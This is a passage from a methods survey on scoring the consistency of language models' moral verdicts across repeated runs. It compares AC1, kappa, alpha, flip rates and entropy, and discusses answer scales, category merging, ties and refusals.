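In Gwet's example, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. They both find it in 118 and disagree about the other 7, so they never agree that it is absent. They agree 94.4% of the time and AC1 is 0.94, but the pooled kappa is −0.03.

AC1 can also be high when raters rarely agree on which cases are the ones of interest. It is 0.67 for the audit question about unintended changes, although only one of the 26 rewrites flagged by either reviewer was flagged by both.

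The weakest step in AC1 is its estimate of how many ratings are random, as the two invented models from earlier sections show. Model A gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, which is equivalent to giving a fixed verdict in 90% of runs and choosing at random in the other 10%. About 19% of its pairs of runs therefore include a random verdict. Model B always gives the same verdict on 80 dilemmas and chooses at random on the other 20, so 20% of its pairs include one. Gwet's formula estimates 48% for Model A and 100% for Model B, because Model B's verdicts happen to be evenly split overall. With the true percentages, the quantity that AC1 is meant to estimate would be 0.90 for Model A and 0.89 for Model B, but their AC1s are 0.87 and 0.80.

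Gwet claims accuracy for AC1 mainly when a trait is very rare or very common, so an even mix of verdicts is not a fair test of the whole proposal. But AC1's dependence on the mix is a problem for comparing models, because two models can have very different mixes on the same dilemmas. A model could raise its AC1 by blaming more people, without becoming more consistent.

### Is the low kappa a mistake?

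*Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that criticism of kappa and alpha has grown since 2013, but that both still dominate in practice. Critics and defenders start from different ideas of what chance means, whether a score should depend on the cases, and what reliability is. A model that condemns everything is a useful test of each idea.

Gwet's objection that kappa treats every rating as random is easy to accept for expert raters. If two doctors find no tumour in 95% of scans, it would be strange to assume they were guessing. But AC1 assumes, as Gwet states openly, that any rating that is not random is correct. This is reasonable for competent doctors but much less safe for a language model, which may return "wrong" regardless of the case.

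Consider a model that ignores the dilemma and answers "wrong" with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.95, Gwet's approach treats it as a model that knows every case to be wrong and tosses a coin one time in ten. AC1 is 0.90. The other scores also improve as the model leans further towards "wrong", and only kappa does not:

| Probability of "wrong" | 50% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
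| Pairwise flip rate | 50% | 18% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Reference flip rate | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Non-unanimity rate, 3 runs | 75% | 27% | 14% | 0% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1 |
| AC1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

When repeats are independent, a model's overall mix of verdicts limits how high its flip rate and entropy can be in the long run. A model that gives one verdict 95% of the time and the other 5% cannot have a pairwise flip rate above 9.5% or an average entropy above 0.29 bits, even if its verdicts are unrelated to the dilemmas. A low flip rate is therefore weak evidence of consistency unless the mix allows a high one.

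Menzner and Leidner also point out that AC1 and PABAK can both be positive when annotators draw their answers independently from the same lopsided distribution. They conclude only that zero means something different for each coefficient, not that kappa is correct.

Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, argue that chance agreement should rise with difficulty because people guess more on hard tasks. They report that expected agreement does rise with difficulty for AC1 but falls for alpha, and conclude that alpha's term measures how skewed the distribution is, not how much people guessed. On a set of flagrant wrongs that a model nearly always condemns, alpha's expected agreement is close to 1, which would imply that the easiest questions involved the most guessing.

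Feng and Zhao seem right about what the term measures, but this is a defect only if the term is supposed to measure guessing. It doesn't have to for repeated runs of one model. When nearly all verdicts are "wrong", even a model that ignores the dilemma really does agree with itself nearly all the time.

Critics also want a score that stays the same when the raters' accuracy is unchanged but the mix of cases changes. Gwet assumes two raters who are as accurate on people with a trait as on people without it. Their rate of agreement then doesn't depend on how common the trait is. Cohen's kappa does depend on this, and falls to zero if everybody or nobody has the trait, even if both raters are excellent. Quarfoot and Levine (2016) use the same standard, which they call robustness, in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*

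Quarfoot and Levine use three invented teams, each estimating the experience of seven pilots, to show that kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. One team gives twenty scores of 1 and a single 2, so it disagrees about only one pilot, yet its Fleiss' kappa is −0.05. Another team disagrees about all seven pilots but gives a much wider range of scores, and it has the highest kappa of the three. In a real study, eight experts rated 12 geometry problems on 14 scales. On a scale for whether a problem encourages a positive view of mathematics, most ratings were similar, but kappa and alpha were only between 0.17 and 0.20. The Brennan–Prediger coefficient was 0.61, and AC2, a version of AC1 for graded answers, was 0.71. Quarfoot and Levine recommend these two coefficients because they vary less with the distribution of cases.

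Xie (2013) also prefers AC1 to Cohen's kappa, using S as the reference for comparing them. This choice favours AC1 from the start. S does not change with the verdict mix, so kappa, which falls sharply when one verdict dominates, will look wrong by comparison.

Defenders of kappa reject the demand for robustness. Moons and Vandervieren contrast Gwet's view with that of Helena Kraemer and colleagues. On the Kraemer view, a team that has seen almost only rookie pilots has not yet shown that it can recognise a veteran, even if its members agree almost perfectly. By the same reasoning, a model that has condemned 100 flagrant wrongs has not yet shown that it can recognise a permissible act.

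Krippendorff treats variation as part of what reliability means. Data are reliable if they can stand in for the things they describe, so their values must vary when those things do. Feng and Zhao report that Krippendorff, in a reply to Feng, stressed that reliability data need enough variance for alpha to be informative. They answer that intercoder reliability concerns whether coders give consistent results, not whether researchers can rely on the data. They add that the paradox persists even when data meet Krippendorff's criterion for sufficient information.

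A model that condemns everything is fully reliable in Feng and Zhao's sense, because it always gives the same result. In Krippendorff's sense, its reliability is unknown. Both descriptions are accurate, and both matter to people who want moral advice, because they want an answer that will be the same tomorrow and that depends on what they did.

A low kappa is not evidence that a model often changes its verdict. With a 95/5 mix of verdicts, kappa can fall to zero at a flip rate below 10%. But a high AC1 does not show that the verdicts distinguish dilemmas. Menzner and Leidner report an argument by Werner Vach and Oke Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model instead of giving a better estimate of the same quantity. For a test of moral consistency, AC1 seems the hardest of these scores to justify, because the flip rate already measures repetition without any assumption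 about guessing, and kappa measures whether verdicts distinguish dilemmas.

### Adding dilemmas that should get the other verdict

Some of the dispute disappears if researchers change the test set instead of the coefficient. Suppose a test consists of 100 acts that nearly everyone considers wrong. One model, the *recogniser*, returns the expected verdict 95% of the time. Another, the *constant accuser*, returns "wrong" 95% of the time whatever the dilemma. Their results on this test are indistinguishable. The researchers then add 100 acts that nearly everyone considers harmless, and the recogniser now answers "not wrong" to 95% of those:

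| Score | Either model, 100 wrongs only | Recogniser, all 200 | Constant accuser, all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| S | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AC1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

Gwet's complaint applies to the recogniser, whose kappa was zero at first only because of the cases it received. Krippendorff's requirement explains why nobody could tell until the researchers added the harmless acts. Kappa separates the models on the full set, but the flip rate, entropy and S do not. AC1 is higher for the constant accuser because that model's verdicts are more lopsided.

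The labels of the added dilemmas are used only to make the set varied, not to calculate kappa. Kappa would also be 0.81 for a model that reversed every verdict, condemning harmless acts and excusing wrongs. Detecting such a reversal requires an answer key, which people can easily agree on for flagrant wrongs but not for hard dilemmas.

*Semiotic Relations and Proof Methods* includes a test of this kind. Most of its legal arguments were inferences, so the models could have used that label often because they responded to the arguments or because they defaulted to it. The researchers added 40 legal arguments of rare types. Some argued that an earlier case did not apply, which requires comparing cases and should therefore count as analogy. The models labelled 11 of 22 such arguments as analogy, compared with 4 of 79 that cited earlier cases as authority for a rule. Both types mention earlier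 cases about equally often, so citations alone would not explain the difference. The labels clearly depended on the arguments, although the models missed half of the expected analogies.

When researchers can no longer add cases, they can still report how often each verdict recurs when the dilemma is run again. Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed these two rates, known as positive and negative agreement, in response to their own paradox, and Menzner and Leidner recommend checking them alongside any overall coefficient. In the 90/10 example at the start of this section, "wrong" recurs 94% of the time and "not wrong" 50%. After a verdict of "not wrong", another run is therefore as likely as not to return "wrong", which neither the 10% flip rate nor the kappa of 0.44 makes obvious. The 50% figure rests on only 20 verdicts, so it needs a wide margin of error. If a model always answers "wrong", the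 rate for "not wrong" is undefined.

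## How the number of answer options changes each score

Most of the examples so far had two possible verdicts, but researchers offer models anywhere from two to 201 answers. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* spans that range with the same 20 dilemmas, using two-way choices and whole-number scales from 0 to 10, 0 to 100, −10 to +10 and −100 to +100. A model is much more likely to repeat "wrong" than "63", so some consistency scores get worse as the number of options grows. Others improve when a researcher adds options that the model never uses.

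### A model that answers at random

Suppose a model picks one of K options uniformly at random, whatever the dilemma. Two runs then match with probability 1/K, so the pairwise flip rate is 1 − 1/K.

| Score | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options | 7 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 50% | 67% | 80% | 86% |
| Non-unanimity rate, 3 runs | 75% | 89% | 96% | 98% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.81 |
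| Normalised entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fleiss' kappa, S and AC1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is equally random in every column. Its flip rates and entropy rise only because more options give two answers more ways to differ. Kappa stays at zero because the agreement expected by chance falls as fast as the observed agreement. *Normalised entropy* stays at 1 because it is entropy divided by its maximum, which is log₂ K bits for K options.

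A model that answers at random has a flip rate of 50% with two options and 80% with five, so a flip rate of 20% is 40% of the random rate with two options but only 25% with five. This makes it hard to compare studies. Madur's two-way verdicts varied on at most 7% of scenarios over three runs, while the five-way verdicts that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected varied on 4–13% of dilemmas. Some of that gap could come from the number of options, though the models and dilemmas also differed. The maximum of the divergence that Moore and colleagues use also depends on the number of answers, so a score of 0.40 is 87% of the worst possible score with two answers but 71% with three.

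Normalised entropy corrects for the number of answer options only if there are enough runs. With three runs, the normalised entropy of a model that answers at random averages 0.69 for two options and 0.52 for five. With ten runs, the averages are 0.92 and 0.85. On a scale of whole numbers from −100 to +100, ten runs can produce at most ten different answers, so the measured entropy can't exceed 3.32 bits, which is 43% of the maximum.

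Random answers get a chance-corrected score of zero on any scale, but the score for real answers can vary with the number of options. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), human annotators rated how certain people seemed in their verdicts on Reddit dilemmas. Alpha was 0.69 on a four-point scale and 0.58 on a five-point scale. The annotators also found the four-point scale more coherent, so alpha may have been lower on the five-point scale because the extra option was hard to apply.

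### Options that the model never uses

The coin-tosser from the section on entropy gives each of two verdicts half the time on every dilemma. If the researcher adds three more options and the model never picks them, three of its scores change even though its behaviour stays the same. The same happens to Model B, which splits evenly between two verdicts on only 20 of its 100 dilemmas.

| Score | Coin-tosser, 2 options | Coin-tosser, 5 options | Model B, 2 options | Model B, 5 options |
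|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Normalised entropy | 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| S | 0 | 0.375 | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| AC1 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The first three scores depend only on the verdicts that occur. Normalised entropy falls because its maximum is now log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits instead of 1. S rises because its expected agreement, one divided by the number of options, drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The coin-tosser therefore gets (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375.

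AC1 is affected even more. For K options with overall shares p₁, p₂ and so on, Gwet's expected agreement is

[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + …] / (K − 1).

For the model that answers by coin toss, the sum in brackets is 0.5 with either list. Dividing it by 4 instead of 1 lowers expected agreement from 0.5 to 0.125, and AC1 becomes (0.5 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125) = 0.43, which is moderate agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

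Statisticians have long argued about this property of S. Warrens (2012), in *The effect of combining categories on Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S*, reports that Scott (1955) and Zwick (1988) noted that unused categories inflate S, and that De Mast considers the criticism misguided. S has some merit here, because a model that was offered five options and only ever used two behaved less randomly than it could have. But this doesn't help a person who gets "wrong" today and "not wrong" tomorrow. A researcher could also raise the coin-tosser's S towards 0.5 just by adding absurd options to the list.

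Software can set the number of categories without the researcher noticing. By default, one R function that computes agreement coefficients counts only the categories that appear in the data. Its manual, hosted by the software archive CRAN, advises users to list every possible category if some were never used. Under this default, if the coin-tosser answered "not enough information" once in thousands of runs, the number of categories would rise from two to three. S would then rise from about 0 to 0.25 and AC1 from about 0 to 0.33, making the model look more consistent.

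Van Nuenen and Sachdeva divide entropy by its maximum for five verdicts, but models that had to choose from the list rarely used the fifth, "no verdict". It made up 0.2% of verdicts when the explanation came first and 2.0% when the instructions were in the system message. Dividing by the maximum for four verdicts instead would raise every model's average by 16%, for example from 0.157 to 0.182 for DeepSeek V3.

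This would not change how the four models compare with one another, but it affects comparisons with other studies. DeepSeek's average entropy is 0.36 bits, which would normalise to 0.36 in a study with two options instead of 0.157. Reporting raw entropy in bits together with the number of options avoids the confusion.

### Merging verdicts

Researchers can also reduce the number of options after the test by merging verdicts. This can lower the flip rate but never raise it, because answers that matched before the merge still match. Kappa, however, can rise or fall.

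Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, uses an example in which 200 pairs of parents each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. These are the results of merging each pair of descriptions, with S added for comparison:

| Descriptions merged | Parents who disagree | S | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
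| 1 and 2 | 18% | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 20% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 and 3 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The merger that removes the most disagreement gives the lowest kappa. Merging descriptions 1 and 2, the two most popular, puts 85% of all answers into one category, so parents would agree 74% of the time by chance.

Merging two categories raises kappa only if people confuse them more often, relative to chance, than they confuse categories in general. One parent chose description 2 and the other chose 3 in 8% of cases, compared with 9% expected by chance, so the distinction carried almost no information and merging the two raises kappa. For descriptions 1 and 2 the figures are 12% and 33%, so merging them discards a distinction on which the parents mostly agreed.

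Warrens proves that, trivial cases aside, every table with three or more categories has one way of merging categories that raises kappa and another that lowers it. This also holds for repeated runs, because Fleiss' kappa equals Cohen's kappa calculated on a table of all ordered pairs of runs. Researchers who try several mergers can therefore choose whether their model looks more or less consistent. Warrens cautions against merging categories on statistical grounds alone. It is safest to choose any merger before the test, based on what the verdicts mean.

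Van Nuenen and Sachdeva merge their verdicts according to whether the narrator is to blame, because that is what people on the forum ask. "The narrator is at fault" and "everyone is at fault" form one group, and "the other party is at fault" and "no one is at fault" form the other. When two people sorted free-form replies into verdicts, merging raised their kappa from 0.57 to 0.76. Most of their disagreements had been between neighbouring labels, such as "the narrator is at fault" and "everyone is at fault".

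The same merger greatly changes how GPT-4.1 compares with Qwen2.5 72B. When GPT-4.1 changed its verdict after a rewrite, the narrator's blame status stayed the same 72% of the time, compared with 22% for Qwen2.5 72B.

| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| All flips, as a share of verdicts (recalculated) | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Share of flips that reverse the narrator's blame status | 28% | 78% |
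| Reversals, as a share of verdicts (recalculated) | 3.3% | 10.2% |

The paper does not publish the first and last rows. They come from its flip rates for each family of rewrites, weighted by the number of rewrites in the family (three surface edits, two changes of viewpoint and six persuasion edits). Applying the same weighting to all four models reproduces the paper's overall rate of 12.4%.

The two models have similar flip rates, but Qwen reverses its answer to the narrator's question about three times as often. If flips were spread evenly across the other three verdicts that assign or withhold blame, two thirds of them would be reversals. GPT-4.1's share is far below that, and Qwen's is above it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva link the difference to how rarely Qwen uses the verdicts between the two extremes. GPT-4.1 often moves from "you are at fault" to "you both are", while Qwen tends to switch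 the blame from one party to the other.

Flips after the story is rewritten also seem to be more serious than flips that happen by chance. Across all four models, 58% of the flips after a rewrite were reversals, compared with 45% of the flips between repeated runs of the same post. This difference is uncertain because there were only 78 flips between repeated runs.

Merging the answers into "one party alone is at fault" and "everyone or no one is at fault" would instead favour Qwen. Every flip that leaves the narrator's status unchanged crosses between these groups, so GPT-4.1 would still have a flip rate of at least 8.4%. Qwen's minimum would be 2.9%, and its true rate would probably be closer to that than to 13% because it rarely splits the blame. This merger is less useful to a narrator who wants to know whether they did something wrong, but it might suit a study of how models handle shared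 responsibility.

### Ordered answers

Merging makes some flips count fully and others not at all. If the answers have a natural order, alpha can instead weight each flip by its size. Suppose two models rate six acts twice each, from 1 ("clearly acceptable") to 5 ("clearly wrong"):

| Dilemma | Small-step model | Large-step model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
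| 4 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 5 | 4, 5 | 1, 5 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | 1, 5 |

Each model changes its answer on two dilemmas, and each gives four 1s, four 4s and four 5s overall. But the small-step model only switches between 4 and 5, which are both degrees of "wrong", while the large-step model switches between 1 and 5, the two ends of the scale.

| Score | Small-step model | Large-step model |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise flip rate | 33% | 33% |
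| Average entropy (bits) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alpha, unordered | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Alpha, ordinal distances | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Alpha, numerical distances | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The first four scores treat the numbers as labels, so they can't distinguish the models. Ordinal alpha measures the distance between two answers by how many of the table's answers lie between them, counting half of those at each end. The distance from 4 to 5 is half of the 4s plus half of the 5s, or 2 + 2 = 4. The distance from 1 to 5 is half of the 1s, all of the 4s and half of the 5s, or 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. Alpha squares these distances, so a flip from 4 to 5 counts as 16 and a flip from 1 to 5 counts as 64.

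The average disagreement between two runs on the same dilemma is therefore 5.3 for the small-step model and 21.3 for the large-step model. For two answers drawn at random from either model's table, the average disagreement is 23.3. Alpha is one minus the ratio of same-dilemma disagreement to random-pair disagreement, which gives 0.77 for the small-step model and 0.08 for the large-step model.

Unused options don't affect ordinal distances. Neither model ever answers 2 or 3, so the step from 1 to 4 is no larger than the step from 4 to 5. The numerical version squares the difference between the ratings themselves, so a flip from 1 to 5 counts sixteen times as much as one from 4 to 5. It assumes that the points on the scale are evenly spaced, which may be reasonable for a rating from 0 to 100 but is doubtful for "agree" and "strongly agree", where ordinal distances seem safer.

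Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, used ordinal alpha to check a model that graded other models. GPT-4.1-mini used a scale from 1 to 4 to score how strongly sellers in a simulated market were coordinating. It scored each of 500 trading rounds ten times at a temperature of 0.1, and ordinal alpha was 0.948.

Even with such a high value, small changes can be frequent. If the four scores were equally common and the model never moved by more than one point, 13% of pairs of runs could differ. Reporting a flip rate beside ordinal alpha would show how often the score changed.

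Agrawal and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.995, which is a different coefficient despite sharing the name "alpha". It estimates the reliability of the sum of all ten scores. A standard formula for combining repeated measurements gives almost exactly this value when the reliability of a single run is 0.948. The single-run figure is the relevant one for someone who asks a model once.

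### Ratings of a patient's responsibility

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, the August 2026 study of healthcare judgments, shows how difficult repeated ratings are to interpret without a graded score. In each scenario, two patients need the same treatment, such as a kidney transplant, and one of them has a habit such as smoking or heavy drinking. The models rated that patient's responsibility on a five-point scale in one set of scenarios and a seven-point scale in another. For each question, the study reports how often a model gave its most common answer over ten runs. These are the questions with the highest and lowest medians on each scale:

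| Question about the patient | Options | Median share of most common answer | Published chance level | Average for random answers, ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the habit | 5 | 84% | 20% | 38% |
| Responsible for missing out on treatment | 5 | 68% | 20% | 38% |
| At fault for missing out on treatment | 7 | 73% | 14% | 32% |
| Responsible for the habit | 7 | 63% | 14% | 32% |

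As the section on flip rates explained, the last column is a fairer comparison than the published chance levels.

Responsibility for the habit appears on both scales, and its median falls from 84% on the first to 63% on the seven-point scale. The study attributes the lower figures on the seven-point scale partly to the wider choice of answers. Chance explains little of this drop, since the average for random answers falls by only six percentage points. The wider scale more likely lowers the median by splitting one answer into two. A model that always answers "yes" on the first scale might alternate between "agree" and "somewhat agree" on the second without changing its view. The scenarios also differed, because the second set varied what the patient knew about the health risks.

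The conversation may have added variation. Each run was a separate session in which the model answered questions about several scenarios in a row, with its earlier answers still in its context. Two runs of the same question were not exact repeats, because they could follow different earlier answers.

A median share of 63% for the most common answer could mean that most of the other answers were one point away, or that the models sometimes excused patients whom they usually held responsible. Ordinal alpha would help distinguish these cases, as would the share of runs within one point of the usual answer.

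## Ties, undecided answers and refusals

The scores described so far require a usable verdict from every run and a single most common verdict for each dilemma. With moral dilemmas, both conditions often fail. A model may reply "it depends", refuse to answer, or split its runs evenly between "wrong" and "not wrong". Researchers sometimes treat all three outcomes as ties, although the outcomes mean different things. The rule for handling them can change a flip rate by more than 20 percentage points.

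### What counts as a tie

A *tie verdict* is a reply that favours neither side, such as "it depends" or "both options are equally bad". It is a judgment about the dilemma, and a model that gives it every time is consistent. Some verdicts only resemble ties. "Everyone is at fault", one of the five options in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit conflicts, is a definite judgment against both parties, and "not enough information" defers the judgment until more is known.

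A refusal or an unreadable reply contains no verdict. The model may decline because the topic triggers a safety rule, or it may answer in a format that the researcher's software can't interpret.

An *even split* is a property of a whole row of runs. If a model answers "wrong" five times and "not wrong" five times, the row has no most common verdict, even though each reply was a clear verdict.

These cases are easy to confuse. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* flags refusals and does not score them. They made up 4.3% of trials, mostly on two veterinary dilemmas that the main analysis leaves out. But 118 of the 121 replies flagged for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite discussed the dilemma and only declined to put a number on it. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) counted some GPT-4o replies as unclear answers instead of refusals because they began with an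 apology for not answering but then discussed the dilemma at length.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues deliberately merged declared ties with even splits. During training, their model compared its own moral arguments in pairs, in both orders, and the reward counted a pair as a tie if the preferred argument changed with the order. This makes sense for training, because neither outcome identifies a better argument, but it would be misleading as a measure of consistency. When the untrained model judged 15,000 pairs of human arguments, it left 33.5% unresolved, declaring a tie on only 3.6% and contradicting itself on the other 29.9%.

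### One dilemma under four rules

Suppose ten runs on one dilemma give five "wrong", two "not wrong" and three "it depends". Ten runs make 45 pairs. Ten of these set "wrong" against "not wrong", 21 set a decided run against an undecided one, and 14 match. The scores depend on what the researcher does with the three undecided runs:

| Rule for "it depends" | Pairs that differ | Pairwise flip rate | Reference flip rate | Entropy (bits) |
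|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 10 of 21 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Keep it as a third verdict | 31 of 45 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.49 |
| Count it as "not wrong" | 25 of 45 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Count it as half a disagreement with either verdict | 20.5 of 45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | – |

The last rule gives a pair such as "wrong" and "it depends" half a point, so the total is 10 + 21 × 0.5 = 20.5. Alpha also allows graded distances like this, although its numerical version squares them and would give such a pair a quarter of a point. Entropy has no equivalent because it doesn't measure how far apart two verdicts are.

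Keeping "it depends" as a third verdict shows how often two people would receive different answers, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* treats ties this way in its flip rate. Dropping it shows how often the model's definite verdicts conflict. Counting it as "not wrong" is reasonable if the researcher only cares whether the verdict is "wrong", but the flip rate depends heavily on which side is chosen. If the researcher counted the same three replies as "wrong", the split would be eight to two and the flip rate 0.36. The half-point rule avoids choosing a side, but the data don't show that a half is the right weight.

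Normalising entropy changes which of the three versions is the most scattered. The three-verdict version has the highest entropy in bits, but this is 94% of the maximum for three options, while the "not wrong" version's 1 bit is 100% of the maximum for two.

Keeping the third verdict is useful because both scores can then be divided into parts. The flip rate of 69% consists of 22% outright contradictions and 47% pairs in which only one run reached a decision. The entropy of 1.49 bits consists of 0.88 bits for whether the model decides at all and 0.60 bits for which verdict it then gives (0.7, the share of decided runs, times 0.86). These parts distinguish a model that reverses its verdicts from one that only sometimes fails to decide, even if their totals are the same.

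### Three rules that estimate different quantities

Rao and Callison-Burch analyse the same choice for language models that grade texts and may answer "cannot assess". They consider the verdict each grader would have given if it had been unable to abstain. Excluding abstentions measures agreement only on the items where both graders gave a verdict. The result matches agreement over all items only under assumptions about why graders abstain, for example that abstaining is unrelated to the item or the verdict.

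That assumption is implausible for moral dilemmas, since a model presumably answers "it depends" more often when the case is close. In the ten-run example, the three undecided runs could have gone either way under a forced choice, giving a flip rate anywhere from 0.36 to 0.56. Dropping the undecided runs gives 0.48, which is within this range but is only a guess at the true figure.

Recoding abstentions as negative verdicts discards the information the extra option was meant to collect, because a grader that abstains when unsure gets the same score as one that gives a negative verdict instead. Keeping abstention as a category preserves this information, but the researcher must then decide how serious each kind of disagreement is. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that graders can rank differently under kappa, which treats all disagreements alike, than under a version of alpha that places "cannot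 assess" between the other verdicts.

They work through an example with 100 items. It compares a model with a human, but the table is symmetrical and could equally describe two runs of one model:

| Rule | Items used | Flip rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude abstentions | 70 | 29% | 0.42 |
| Count them as negative | 100 | 30% | 0.39 |
| Keep them as a third category | 100 | 40% | 0.37 |

Rao and Callison-Burch also surveyed 24 papers on language models as graders. Some researchers excluded ties, refusals and invalid replies, and others merged them into a valid category, but they almost never presented this as a deliberate choice. The study that introduced MT-Bench was unusually clear, reporting agreement with and without ties. The prompts in another system, RAGAS, mention insufficient information, but the results do not report it as a separate outcome.

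They advise naming the rule beside every score and reporting the rates of abstentions, ties and invalid replies as results in their own right. Researchers who exclude replies should also state the *coverage*, the share that remains, and check whether abstentions cluster on particular prompts, models or difficult items. The advice applies directly to moral judgment, although the surveyed papers were not about it.

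*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026), a study of social pressure on moral judgments, excludes replies that neither its software nor a second model could classify, and reports that these made up less than 2% of replies in every condition. From this figure, readers can work out that fewer than 4% of pairs of runs can include an excluded reply, so no rule for handling these replies could change a pairwise flip rate by more than four percentage points.

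### When many replies contain no verdict

Coverage can be far lower than 98%. Himmelreich asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save five. Over 100 runs of the prompt "Should I pull the lever?", 14% of replies said yes, 17% said no, 48% gave no clear answer and 21% were refusals.

If we drop the non-answers, the remaining 31 replies have a pairwise flip rate of 0.51, so the model seems to answer at random. The rate rises to 0.68 if we keep unclear answers and refusals as two further categories. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible", the model said yes 99% of the time, which can't be inferred from either rate.

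Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice triggered the non-answers, and that researchers must analyse them, not exclude them. The case for analysing them is strong, because their share was unstable. Nine days earlier, the same version of the model had given no clear answer to the same prompt only about half the time. GPT-4o is an old model, but a change in a provider's safety filters could affect a newer one in the same way.

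Refusals can also be concentrated in one model. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Gemma 2 9B gave no usable answer to 99.2% of the yes-or-no questions in a set where the prompt directly stated people's demographic identity. When the prompt hid the identity in a puzzle, the figure fell to between 1.5% and 3.4%. Most of the other models almost always answered both versions. A consistency score for Gemma on the direct questions would be based on less than 1% of its replies.

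Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a milder version of this when they removed the forced choice and sent only the text of each Reddit conflict. On the unedited posts, 21.0% of replies then gave no verdict, though the models had rarely chosen that option when it was on the list. The models often offered sympathy and practical advice instead.

The true share is probably lower than 21%. A small model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the free replies into verdicts. In a validation sample, it assigned "no verdict" to 40% of replies, while two people assigned it to 15–19%. If the model overcounted by the same factor everywhere, the true share would be 8–10%. This correction is rough because the sample was chosen to include many ambiguous replies.

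The way replies without a verdict are counted matters here too. Removing the forced choice changed 55% of verdicts. Nearly all of the 21% of free replies without a verdict must have counted as changes, since the forced-choice replies almost always contained one. Among the free replies that did contain a verdict, about 43% differed from the forced-choice verdict. Both figures are high, but the lower one better measures how often the free reply assigned blame differently.

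### Even splits and the missing majority

The reference flip rate is usually measured against the most common verdict, and an even split doesn't have one. Either verdict can serve as the reference without changing that row's flip rate. If five runs return "wrong" and five return "not wrong", half of them differ from the reference whichever verdict the researcher picks.

The choice of reference verdict matters when the researcher compares the row with a reworded version of the dilemma. If the new wording produces "wrong" in all ten runs, the flip rate is 0% with "wrong" as the reference and 100% with "not wrong". Picking the reference at random gives 50% on average, but a fixed rule, such as always taking the first verdict listed, can bias the whole comparison.

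Many researchers avoid the choice by dropping these dilemmas, which removes the ones on which the model is least consistent. With two runs per dilemma, every disagreement is an even split, so any model would get a flip rate of zero. The bias shrinks with more runs but does not disappear quickly. These are the reference flip rates to expect for the two invented models, where Model A splits 95/5 on every dilemma and Model B splits 50/50 on a fifth of them:

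| Runs per dilemma | Model A, splits kept | Model A, splits dropped | Model B, splits kept | Model B, splits dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.053 |
| True value | 0.050 | – | 0.100 | – |

Dropping even splits hardly affects Model A, which rarely produces them. With four runs, it removes more than a third of Model B's coin-toss dilemmas. Model B then looks steadier than Model A, although its true flip rate is twice as high. Model B's flip rate is also too low when splits are kept, because each run still helps choose the reference answer it is compared with.

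An odd number of runs prevents ties between two verdicts, but ties can still occur when there are more options. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used three runs and five verdicts, and dropped 40 of their 2,939 dilemmas (1.4%) because all three runs gave different verdicts. Even if every later verdict on those dilemmas had flipped, the flip rate would have risen from 12.4% to no more than 13.6%. A study with fewer dilemmas, closer cases or less consistent models could lose a much larger share. The pairwise flip rate avoids this problem because it needs no reference verdict and can use every row.

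### Can a model look steadier by declaring more ties?

A model that answers every dilemma with "it depends" has a flip rate and an entropy of zero. *A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats refusals as fully consistent, arguing that a refusal asserts nothing and so can't contradict another answer. It gives them no credit for decisive usefulness.

Occasional ties have a less obvious effect. Suppose a model chooses between "wrong" and "not wrong" by coin toss whenever it decides, but returns "it depends" in a random share of runs:

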